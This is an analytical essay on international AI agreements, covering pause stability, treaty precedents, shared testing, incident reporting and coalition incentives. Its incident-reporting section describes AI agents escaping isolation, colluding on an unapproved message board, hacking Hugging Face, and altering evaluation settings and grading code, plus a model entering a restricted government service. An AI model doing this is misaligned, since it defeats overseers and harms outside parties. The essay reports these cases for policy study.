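Gan presents month 18.9 as an illustration because nobody has measured the payoffs. The most revealing test replaces the game's risks of catastrophe with those in the scenario behind the model. The game assumes a 40 percent risk if both countries race. The scenario's figures, taken from the AI Futures Project, are 80 percent for a race from the start and 2.3 percent for a completed 36-month pause.

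When the race is more dangerous, the agreement is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, even though the added danger might be expected to make the pause more secure. At first, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let cheating go unanswered than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after six months. Four months later, the agreement is no longer supportable because the window for answering a secret advance is too short.

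Gan also tests a milder case, in which a race carries a 28 percent risk. The threat to restart is then credible from the first day, but the pause prevents less harm, so the countries will pay less to monitor it. The agreement is supportable only through month 0.1, or through month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. The baseline is therefore fairly favourable to an agreement, because governments fear a race enough to pay for a pause but not so much that they would never restart.

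Other assumptions also make the agreement last longer. In the game, every finding is true and both countries know it. If there were instead a 10 percent chance that a false alarm would start a race, whether or not anyone had cheated, the pause would be worth less, the ceiling on monitoring would fall by a tenth, and the last supportable month would be about 16. Gan also counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes. If inspections also exposed secrets worth 0.5 to each country, as in the earlier example, the agreement would end just before month 6.

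In the simulation, the leader reaches the level of top experts first even if it ignores a breakout for the full 36 months. It restarts with so many more chips that reaching that level then takes 3.6 months, compared with 18 without a pause. Gan treats the follower as having won once it passes the paused leader, but that lead is temporary and matters only if the follower can use it in the meantime, for example by attacking the leader's data centres. If the goal is to reach expert level first, the follower has much less reason to cheat, and the deadline for answering its breakout does not apply.

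Gan may understate the agreement's strength by assuming that the follower can run its whole normal programme in secret, which counting chips is meant to prevent. If the follower can hide only 1.5 percent of its chips, in line with Plan A's target, its own research runs at about 12 percent of the normal rate under Gan's assumption about computing power and speed. Because research speed doubles every year, this pushes the clock back by three years, to about month 55. By then, too little of a five-year pause would remain for the breakout to succeed.

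That is probably the best argument for tracking chips closely, but it needs two qualifications. Plan A's 98.5 percent is a share of all the world's chips. If the follower owned a quarter of them and all the missing ones, it would be hiding 6 percent of its own stock, and the time to answer would run out at about month 43. Small projects are also harder to find than large ones, so each unit of monitoring would probably cost more.

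Even when every condition holds, both states racing is still an equilibrium, so the model shows only that cooperation is possible, not that governments will choose it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, considers it far-fetched that two states would fail to settle on the better outcome if coordination were their only problem. He argues that rivals who understand each other perfectly can still fight because they can't commit to keeping a bargain.

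### When one side expects to grow stronger

Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. With no sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. The prospect of meeting again doesn't deter them, because a dead man can't retaliate. AI agreements have the same problem if a breakout would be decisive, leaving the other side unable to retaliate.

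A second version of the problem arises without a surprise attack, when one state is growing stronger relative to another. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its strength later, but once it is stronger it will have every reason to demand more. The declining state can foresee this and may attack while it still has the advantage, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army in this way, and Russia could not credibly promise to hold back in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War on its own, but thinks it made Germany more willing to risk a world war.

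Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a common mechanism in these cases. A bargain breaks down when power shifts by more, in a single period, than the two sides save by not fighting. Let s be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war, and k the share of the prize that a war would destroy. If both states are patient, they fight when

s × (1 − k) > k.

If a war would destroy 20 percent of the prize, a shift in power of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. If it would destroy half, no shift is large enough to cause one. A slow shift is less dangerous than a sudden one of the same size, because the states can adjust their bargain as the shift happens.

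With AI, a state could secure a share of the prize through an unrestrained race or a war, both of which would be damaging. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence.

In Gan's pause, unlike in Powell's cases, visible power does not shift. Each country's ability to break out grows instead, which makes the danger easier to overlook. A government that notices the danger and expects to be unable to answer a breakout in month 24 may prefer to leave the pause and restart in month 18, while it is still clearly ahead. The model omits this incentive because Gan solves the game separately for each review date.

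The deterrent to cheating in Gan's game is the chance that the rival will find out and restart before the breakout succeeds. That threat works even if the two countries never expect to cooperate again, so a known end date doesn't unravel the agreement as it does cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state doesn't give up some of its future strength to reassure its rival. States sometimes do this by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. The equivalent for AI would be to limit both the growth of chip stocks and the training of new models. In Gan's equations, the time a state has to respond would then stop running down. But better algorithms could still speed up a secret programme, and the limits would be expensive because the same chips also serve customers.

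### The Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. They wanted "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament", according to the treaty in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). The treaty restricted the size and guns of new ships and set a total tonnage for each navy. Japan accepted three-fifths of the American total. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* explains that some in Japan preferred this to an arms race, which the United States would win because it had much more industry. In 1930 the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London, extended the halt in building replacement battleships to the end of 1936.

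The Washington Naval Treaty could not end before 31 December 1936, and a government that wanted to end it had to give two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, after Britain and the United States refused to grant it an equal navy. Time reported that the whole world had long expected this. A second London treaty in 1936 tried to preserve some of the limits until 1942, but Japan and Italy stayed out and it achieved little.

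The treaty ended without a surprise breakout. Battleships took years to build, in shipyards that foreign observers could find. Britain laid down two on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired. Japan laid down the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, that November and commissioned it in December 1941, seven years after giving notice. Japan hid the size of the ship's guns, but the other navies had known for years that they needed to build new battleships.

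This supports the idea that limits last longer when rivals have time to respond. It is weaker evidence for the theory of power shifts, because Japan's industry was still far behind America's in 1934 and Japan had no better prospect of winning a race than before. Its leaders' aims had changed, along with how much risk they would accept. Negotiators can't protect an AI agreement against that kind of change by measuring chips.

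Accounts of how well the parties complied also differ. The encyclopedia article says they respected the limits, whereas Finke writes that several violated the treaty, some only in spirit. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed by building many of them until the 1930 treaty restricted those too.

### Dates, reviews and conditions for lifting limits

A pause also needs a way to end. Finke found that none of the arms control and environmental treaties examined, from the Washington treaty to the Paris climate agreement, sets conditions under which the whole treaty ends because it has achieved its purpose. They mainly cover states that want to leave before then. Many allow a party to withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the party itself usually decides whether they have. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile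 Treaty this way in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and other states still dispute whether that was valid.

Finke rates several ways to lift limits on AI, using criteria that include accuracy and sovereignty. A method is accurate if the limits end when the danger has actually passed, and it protects sovereignty if governments keep enough control over their own policy to be willing to join.

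| What lifts the limits | Accuracy | Ease of verifying | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No recent AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed end date prevents disputes over when the pause ends, but the danger may not have passed by then. Developers can spend the last months preparing to race, and lobbyists know when to press governments not to renew the pause. In Gan's simulation, chips accumulate during the pause, so lifting every limit at once would compress 18 months of progress into less than four months. Finke assumes that governments would raise the limits in steps, which would make the acceleration less abrupt.

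A safety condition addresses the danger directly, but nobody has yet written one that governments could rely on. Finke describes a system that paid testers attacked for 3,000 hours without getting it to answer all ten of a set of harmful questions. When its developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Companies would also work hard to meet the letter of any condition, and a government that expected to win a race would be the first to announce that the condition had been met.

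Finke therefore recommends deciding later. Limits would apply for five years while a new organisation proposed the conditions for lifting them. If governments couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. A state could withdraw with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a large data centre. Finke is mainly concerned that a country outside the agreement might catch up, and would drop the withdrawal clause if no such country existed.

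Gan's dates don't apply exactly to the cap on training Finke has in mind, because AI would keep improving under it. They still suggest that five years is a long time to wait for the first full review. The notice period could also become a weakness. In Gan's example, until about month 33 of the pause, a follower that gave notice and immediately began to advance would still be behind when the leader restarted four months later. After that, four months would be enough for the follower to overtake the leader.

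Gan suggests an earlier restart or a detection standard that tightens over time. A rule that inspectors must find any secret programme within a year would be adequate on the first day of a pause, when catching up takes 12 months. If a programme began a year into the pause and inspectors found it after ten months, they would have met the standard, but the follower would already have been ahead of the leader for more than a month.

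## Shared testing and incident reporting

A pause in AI development fails if one side can pull far ahead before the other notices. Rules on testing and reporting are less demanding because nobody has to stop work to follow them. A state also gains less by breaking them. But breaches are harder to detect, since outsiders can't easily tell whether a test was thorough or whether a state is concealing accidents.

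### What common tests offer

A model's test results depend on how the testers phrase a task, which tools they provide and how many attempts they allow. If two countries test differently, neither can tell whether a foreign model is safer than its own or merely had an easier test. Common methods make the results comparable and let a country with few specialists use what others have developed. If testers in one country report that a new model can break into industrial control systems, other governments can prepare before similar models reach them.

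Developers benefit too, because government testers sometimes find what a company has missed. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's testing body, found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Common tests could also make it easier to sell a model abroad. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted each other's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed agreed methods and is inspected by its own government. A chemical firm doesn't have to repeat its tests for every market. A similar arrangement for AI would reward companies for good testing without the threat of punishment, and companies whose governments stayed out would have to pay for extra tests.

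Government testing bodies have worked on common methods since 2024, when they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members at that point were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, but not China.

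In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. A July 2025 exercise on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, covered leaks of sensitive data, fraud and hacking. The members wanted to improve their methods, not to rank models. So governments can agree on how to test. These exercises don't show whether governments would be honest about a result that gave away a national advantage, because friendly countries testing a public model have little reason to lie.

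### Cheating while appearing to comply

The easiest way to cheat is to test badly. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten, a tester who tries once has a 90 percent chance of missing this, while one who tries 20 times has a 12 percent chance. Both can truthfully report that they ran the agreed test, unless the rules fix the number of attempts.

A developer can also test well but publish selectively, for instance by reporting results for the version with safeguards and leaving out the version without them. It can publish after the model is on sale, when a warning is less useful. Or it can follow the rules for every model it releases and keep a stronger one for its own researchers, which isn't a breach if the rules apply only to released models.

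Such conduct is hard to punish because honest developers do some of the same things. Anthropic's reason for cutting METR's published report, that it might help competitors, was legitimate, but a company with something to hide would give the same one.

Some parts of a testing norm need no policing. Suppose two governments, A and B, each prefer their own test format. Using the same format is worth 3 to each, and using its own is worth a further 1. If A's format becomes the standard, A gets 4 and B gets 3. B would get only 1 by going back to its own format alone, so it stays, even though it would have preferred its own format as the standard. This is nearly a convention in Lewis's sense. But if taking part also revealed secrets that B valued at more than 2, B would do better to leave or to fake its results.

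| Part of the norm | Why a state would follow it | What it could gain by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms, test formats and contact points | Others can understand its results and reach its officials | Almost nothing |
| Tests of released models | Easier sales abroad, and help in finding flaws | Little, because outsiders can often repeat the tests |
| Tests of unreleased models | Earlier warning of new dangers | A lot, because the results show how far ahead it is |
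| Reports of incidents that harm outsiders | Less risk that others mistake an accident for an attack | Some, though a victim may speak up first |
| Reports of incidents inside a laboratory | Other countries report theirs in return | A lot, because few people know |

The first row is a convention, and the second is close to one. The others still leave an incentive to cheat, and a rival would also learn the most from them.

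### What companies did with the Seoul commitments

Companies have already tried a version of these rules without governments to enforce them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and, in the extreme case, would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below them. The companies promised to be open, except about sensitive commercial information, and had only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part.

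Twelve of the 20 signatories had published frameworks by December 2025, when Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded them in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. None of the three Chinese signatories was among the twelve. The graders used 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Most had not put a number on the risk they would accept or specified the abilities at which they would pause development.

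A low score doesn't prove that a company broke a promise, because the graders asked for more than the companies had promised. The missing thresholds are more serious, since the companies had promised to set them. The eight companies that published nothing failed to take the only step anyone could check.

Disputes over the rest were harder to settle. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, and published its first summary of the model's safety tests about three weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. It had called the first version experimental and had said the summary would come with the general release. The commitments did not define a release or set a date for publishing test results, so each side could keep its own interpretation.

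Companies can also change their frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back training unless it already had adequate safeguards. It argued that stopping alone would do little good if competitors carried on. This is how a player in an assurance game behaves once it no longer expects others to restrain themselves. The change also suggests that a pledge to test and publish is easier to keep than a pledge to stop, even for a company that wrote the pledge itself.

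### The Paris Call

The newest commitment is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate," but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

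Those gaps make it nearly impossible to recognise a breach. If a signatory waits six months to tell the others about an accident, it can say it was still investigating, since there is no deadline. If it skips outside testing for a new model, it can say testing wasn't appropriate, and if the model turns out to be dangerous, it can say the risk was acceptable by its own standards. Each of the other signatories would have to judge for itself whether the commitments had been broken, so they are unlikely to respond together.

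Vague terms can be useful because governments and companies that would refuse a 72-hour deadline may accept a general duty to share alerts, get used to sending them and add a deadline later. The nuclear test halt also began without an agreed treaty, but governments could see that it was working. Signatories of the Paris Call, by contrast, could comply for years without knowing whether the others had.

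### Two versions of one agreement

The United States and China stayed out of the Paris Call but made a small agreement of their own. Their officials had first held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. Those talks made little progress, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributed to the delegations' different expertise and aims. In Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents discussed an official dialogue but didn't set one up. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

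China's commerce ministry described the New York talks as the first AI dialogue between China and the United States and placed them under the two countries' existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The presidents then confirmed the arrangement during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the Chinese version of the terms in three sentences. The two sides would establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November 2026 and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

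The White House announced the same three points but referred to a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for it. It added that both leaders had agreed to use this term (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Chinese text used "AI" throughout. The difference could matter in an accident, because a government that wanted to keep quiet could say that the channel did not cover an ordinary model, since it was not a superintelligence. The wording may only reflect taste, as President Trump likes the newer term.

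Each government also said what it would not accept. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for global rules on AI, but is willing to keep talking to Washington.

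Neither announcement limits what anyone may build or test, so the agreement is easy to keep.

### What Bessent promised and what is still missing

Bessent went further in a speech in New York on November 10. He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences and that their interests would not always coincide.

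Governments have less reason to cheat when exchanging test methods than in any other part of shared testing. American officials can explain how they check whether a model helps with bioweapons without revealing how any American model did. This still carries some risk, because a detailed test can show a rival which abilities to build or how to train a model to pass. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited technical information that gives away nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust could get in the way, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On September 8, three American agencies had accused six Chinese firms of copying American models by collecting the models' answers on a large scale, a charge China rejected as groundless. The American list of topics included testing, but China's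 public summary did not mention it.

The incident channel still lacks most of the details it needs to work. EconoTimes noted that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents it covers or what the other side should do after an alert. Berkowitz (2026) had pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained what a notification would contain. EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

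Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides would need designated contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures. He thought they could do this without much trust, since each side only has to accept that both are vulnerable. Agreeing on the classes of incident may be the easiest place to start. In November 2025, more than 30 American and Chinese experts met unofficially in Dubai to discuss a system for ranking AI risks and what each side means by "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

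Even when a channel exists, one side may not answer. After American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, China declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Regular practice would help. Operators of the Cold War link between Washington and Moscow sent test messages every hour, so each side knew the line worked and someone was at the other end. In September the American and Chinese militaries also agreed to complete a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, which might give the AI channel a second route.

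A government might also misuse the channel. If its hackers were caught inside a foreign power grid, it could send an alert blaming a runaway AI agent. The receiving government would have little reason to believe this without evidence, such as records of the agent's actions and proof that the sender had shut it down. If alerts don't include that evidence, both sides will learn to discount even true ones.

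### Whether the November exchange happened

The two presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

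It is unclear whether the dialogue met. Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a date for the dialogue, and Xinhua's account of the presidents' meeting mentions neither a dialogue session nor the incident channel. Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue, so American officials may count the presidents' talk as the exchange they promised. That would satisfy the wording, since neither announcement specified who had to attend or for how long, but it would leave open who staffs the channel.

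The meeting also took place in a bad week for trust, because the United States had again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips on November 16. The presidents expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

### What a reporting duty would have caught in July

The rules would need to cover accidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored.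 OpenAI has also disclosed that on July 19 five agents ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

If only harm to outsiders had to be reported, the first report would have been due after the attack on Hugging Face. It would have been due earlier if near misses also counted, because the message board had already shown that OpenAI's barriers had failed. The July 19 intrusion would count under the wider duty but perhaps not under the narrower one, because OpenAI was the only victim.

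Existing rules give quite different answers:

| Rule | First report | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| European Union code of practice for general-purpose AI | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | At least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| California's 2025 law on frontier AI | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No fixed schedule |
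| Paris Call | No deadline | No deadline |
| US-China channel | No published deadline | No published deadline |

If OpenAI learned of the July 19 intrusion the same day, the European code would have called for a report by July 24. California law would have required one by August 3, but only if it covered the intrusion. The law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone, and models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in July, so lawyers could argue for months about whether OpenAI had to report anything.

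No early report could have contained everything. METR did not publish its findings on the agents' motives until August, and in late September Fortune was still reporting new details, including that the agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. A workable rule would therefore require a short notice within a day or two, stating which systems the agents had reached and whether anyone had stopped them, followed later by a full account. The short notice is the one other countries need, because they may be running similar agents behind similar barriers.

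The threshold Bessent proposed in September, a threat to national security, would probably not have covered the break-in. Yet Chinese developers publish many of their models on Hugging Face, so they had reason to want to know whether anyone had tampered with them. In June 2026, another OpenAI model entered restricted parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI found no sign the model had reached individual patients' records. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would see an intrusion from American computers and would need to hear within hours that it was an accident.

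### Why a state would hide an incident

Reporting an accident can harm the country that reports it. The report embarrasses the government and may provide grounds for a lawsuit. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November, alleging that the company should have foreseen it. Rivals can also learn from a report what the country's systems can do and where their safeguards are weak. And other countries may treat an honest warning as an offence. South Africa told the World Health Organization about the omicron variant of the coronavirus on November 24, 2021, and within days Britain, the European Union and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa.

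A government that stays silent about an accident relies on nobody finding out. The Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 26, 1986, until the evening of April 28, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected radioactive dust. That September, governments adopted a convention that obliges states to notify others immediately if an accident could send radiation across a border. This duty is easier to check because neighbouring countries can measure radiation, whereas an AI agent that escapes its controls inside a company's own network leaves no trace abroad.

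Aviation has dealt with a similar reluctance by protecting people who report. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. If a pilot files within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Governments could likewise agree not to use a prompt report as grounds for sanctions, while keeping the right to act on evidence they find themselves. They would have to exclude deliberate breaches, because otherwise a state could escape sanctions for cheating by reporting it.

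Reciprocity provides a second reason to report. Suppose that two states each have one serious incident a year. Reporting it costs a state 1, and hearing about the other's is worth 3, because it can fix the same weakness at home. Honest reporting therefore gives each state 2 a year. A state that hides an incident saves 1, but if the other finds out, which happens with probability d, they stop sharing for good. With δ as the weight on next year, reporting pays if

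1 ≤ 2dδ / (1 − δ).

If half of all hidden incidents are discovered, a δ of 0.5 is enough to sustain the exchange. If only one in ten is discovered, δ must be at least 0.83. Protection that halves the harm a state suffers from reporting lowers that threshold to 0.67, so it can partly make up for poor detection. The exchange works less well when one state has many more incidents than the other. A state with three incidents for each one of its rival's would lose 3 by reporting its own and gain 3 from its rival's reports, leaving it no better off. The country with the most advanced agents may well be in that position.

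In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk war. This required little trust, because a country whose weapon went off unintentionally would want its rival to know it was an accident. A country whose AI agent accidentally attacked a foreign hospital or power grid would have the same motive, so an agreement to report such attacks could last with little enforcement if the reporting channel had staff and agreed terms.

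Foreign governments would not mistake an accident inside a laboratory for an attack, and reporting one may reveal more about a company's lead than anything the company publishes. The company's own government may not know about the accident, and neither country has said what part companies will play in the channel. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a key missing element. A government can pass on only what its developers tell it, so the duty to report has to start in domestic law, which courts can enforce. California's law also protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Washington would still have to decide whether to tell Beijing, and Beijing would have no way to know if an accident had gone unreported.

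## Giving every necessary party a reason to stay

A lasting AI agreement needs support from more than the American and Chinese leaders who sign it. Taiwan supplies the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands supplies the machines that make them. Other countries could host data centres for companies that want to avoid the limits. Companies, officials and later governments in the United States and China could undo what today's leaders promise. Each of these parties needs a reason to prefer the agreement to the alternatives. Economists who study pollution treaties have worked out how many countries are likely to have such a reason.

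### When a coalition is stable

A coalition of countries is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *Participation Games and international environmental agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) calls these conditions internal and external stability.

Barrett gives an example with five countries. If a country limits its pollution, it loses 4 and every country, including itself, gains 3. A country therefore has a net loss of 1 if it is the only one to do so, but if all five do, each gets 15 − 4 = 11. The countries first decide whether to sign a treaty. Those that sign then do whatever is best for them as a group, and each of the others does what is best for itself.

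| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| 5 | 11 | – | 12 |

Only the coalition of two is stable. If either member left, the other would stop limiting its pollution, and both would get nothing. A third country stays out because it gets 6 as an outsider and would get only 5 as a member. The five countries end up with 22 between them, when they could have had 55.

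Barrett assumes here that members keep their word, but the temptation to forgive cheats sets the same limit. If one of five members cheats for a year, the other four can punish it by polluting the next year while it makes amends. Each of them gets a payoff of 3 by punishing and 11 by forgiving. In a treaty of two, the other country gets 3 by punishing and only 2 by forgiving.

### Why large coalitions gain little

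In Barrett's model, the stable coalition is the smallest one whose members gain by acting together. Its size depends on the cost of restraint. In the table, the benefit to each country stays at 3 and only the cost changes.

| Cost of restraint | Size of stable coalition | Total gain if all five act | Total gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 55 | 22 |
| 7 | 3 | 40 | 24 |
| 10 | 4 | 25 | 20 |
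| 13 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

All five countries join only when restraint is such a burden that four of them would abandon it if the fifth left. In that case, they gain little by cooperating. In one of Barrett's examples, 150 countries all cooperate, but each gives up 149 for a benefit of 150. Barrett concludes that the world's 200 or so states can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains from it are small.

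Cooperation can add little even when the problem is large. Barrett argues that banning the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer was worth so much to industrial countries that each would have wanted a ban even if nobody else followed, so a treaty added little. A treaty would likewise add little for a government that feared AI enough to stop developing it alone.

Barrett treats countries as identical, so his result is less discouraging for AI, where few states could build a frontier model today and an agreement could start with a handful of members. But as training gets cheaper, more states will be able to build dangerous systems, and the agreement will need more of them. A single refusal could also matter more than it does for pollution, where an outsider only fails to help. If one outsider can build a system that endangers everyone, the others' restraint may achieve very little.

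Karp and Simon show that the pessimism about large coalitions also depends on an assumption about costs. In the models they examine, countries choose how much pollution to cut, and each further cut costs more than the last. Earlier studies assumed that the cost of each further cut rises at a steady or increasing rate. If it does, and every cut is equally valuable, a stable coalition can have at most three countries.

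The assumption often fails when countries have more than one technology to choose from. Suppose a small coalition would replace coal with gas, and only a large one would find solar power worth the expense. If any member's departure would make the rest switch back to gas, every member has a strong reason to stay. Karp and Simon prove that stable coalitions can then be any size, even when the gains are large. They dispute the common advice that a treaty must include punishments to succeed, though they don't show that any real problem has the costs their result needs. For AI, an expensive inspection system that is worthwhile only with many members might have a similar effect.

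Karp and Simon also report that experiments moderately supported the prediction of low participation in the simplest version of the game. Other models suggest that coalitions with modest aims can do better than those that seek the full benefit. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, warns that full membership can hide the problem, because countries may all join a treaty that requires too little of each.

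### How the Montreal Protocol changed the choice

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has joined it. Its negotiators combined trade restrictions, a condition for entry into force and, from 1990, payments to poorer countries.

**Trade restrictions.** Members agreed to stop trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Suppose members in the earlier example of five countries with a cost of 4 refuse to trade with outsiders. Each side loses 0.6 for every broken trading link.

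| Countries already in | A further country gets by staying out | It gets by joining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 11.0 |

Once three countries have joined, the other two want to join as well, and then none of the five wants to leave. But a coalition of two is also stable, so the treaty could get stuck at two members.

The Montreal Protocol took effect only after it was ratified by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. In the example, a rule requiring four members would prevent a treaty from taking effect with only two. A country would risk nothing by signing early, because it would have no obligations until the fourth country signed. The fifth country would then want to join.

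**Payments.** Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and richer members set up a fund to cover their additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Barrett argues that the payments made the trade threat fair, because the threat alone would have forced countries to pay for something they cared little about. The payments also created a new problem, because the richer countries had to keep making them.

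In the example, though, four members facing one outsider would each save 0.6 by trading with it after all. Barrett thinks the Montreal threat was believable mainly because, without trade restrictions, production would have moved to countries outside the treaty and undone the members' efforts. When Russia said in the 1990s that it would miss its deadline, other members threatened to restrict its trade. Barrett says the threat worked, but Russia also received foreign money to close its factories, so it is hard to tell how much the threat achieved alone.

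### What an AI coalition could withhold

The ozone layer protects members and outsiders alike, so the negotiators had to find something else to withhold. An AI coalition would face the same problem, because everyone benefits if nobody builds a dangerous system. It could offer its members other benefits instead:

| Benefit | How easily members could withhold it | Weakness as a reason to join |
|---|---|---|
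| Advanced chips | New sales are easy to stop, but buyers keep the chips they have | China is building its own supply |
| Chipmaking equipment | Few companies make it, and machines need parts and servicing | A cut-off takes years to have its full effect |
| Cloud access | The provider can end it within minutes | A state that wants independence will not rely on it |
| Shared safety research | Difficult once anyone publishes it | Withholding it makes outsiders' systems more dangerous to everyone |

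Access to chips and chipmaking equipment is the strongest incentive. The Dutch company ASML has long been the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A country with no chip industry could gain a lot from guaranteed supplies, and it would lose them if it let a company train banned models on its territory. Cloud access is also a suitable incentive for smaller countries. It is better to share safety research with non-members too, since members would suffer from an accident that the research could have helped prevent.

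A Montreal-style entry condition could require members to control most of the world's advanced chip production. That would be awkward because most of this production is in Taiwan, which China does not recognise as a state. Taiwan would probably have to take part through its companies or a separate arrangement.

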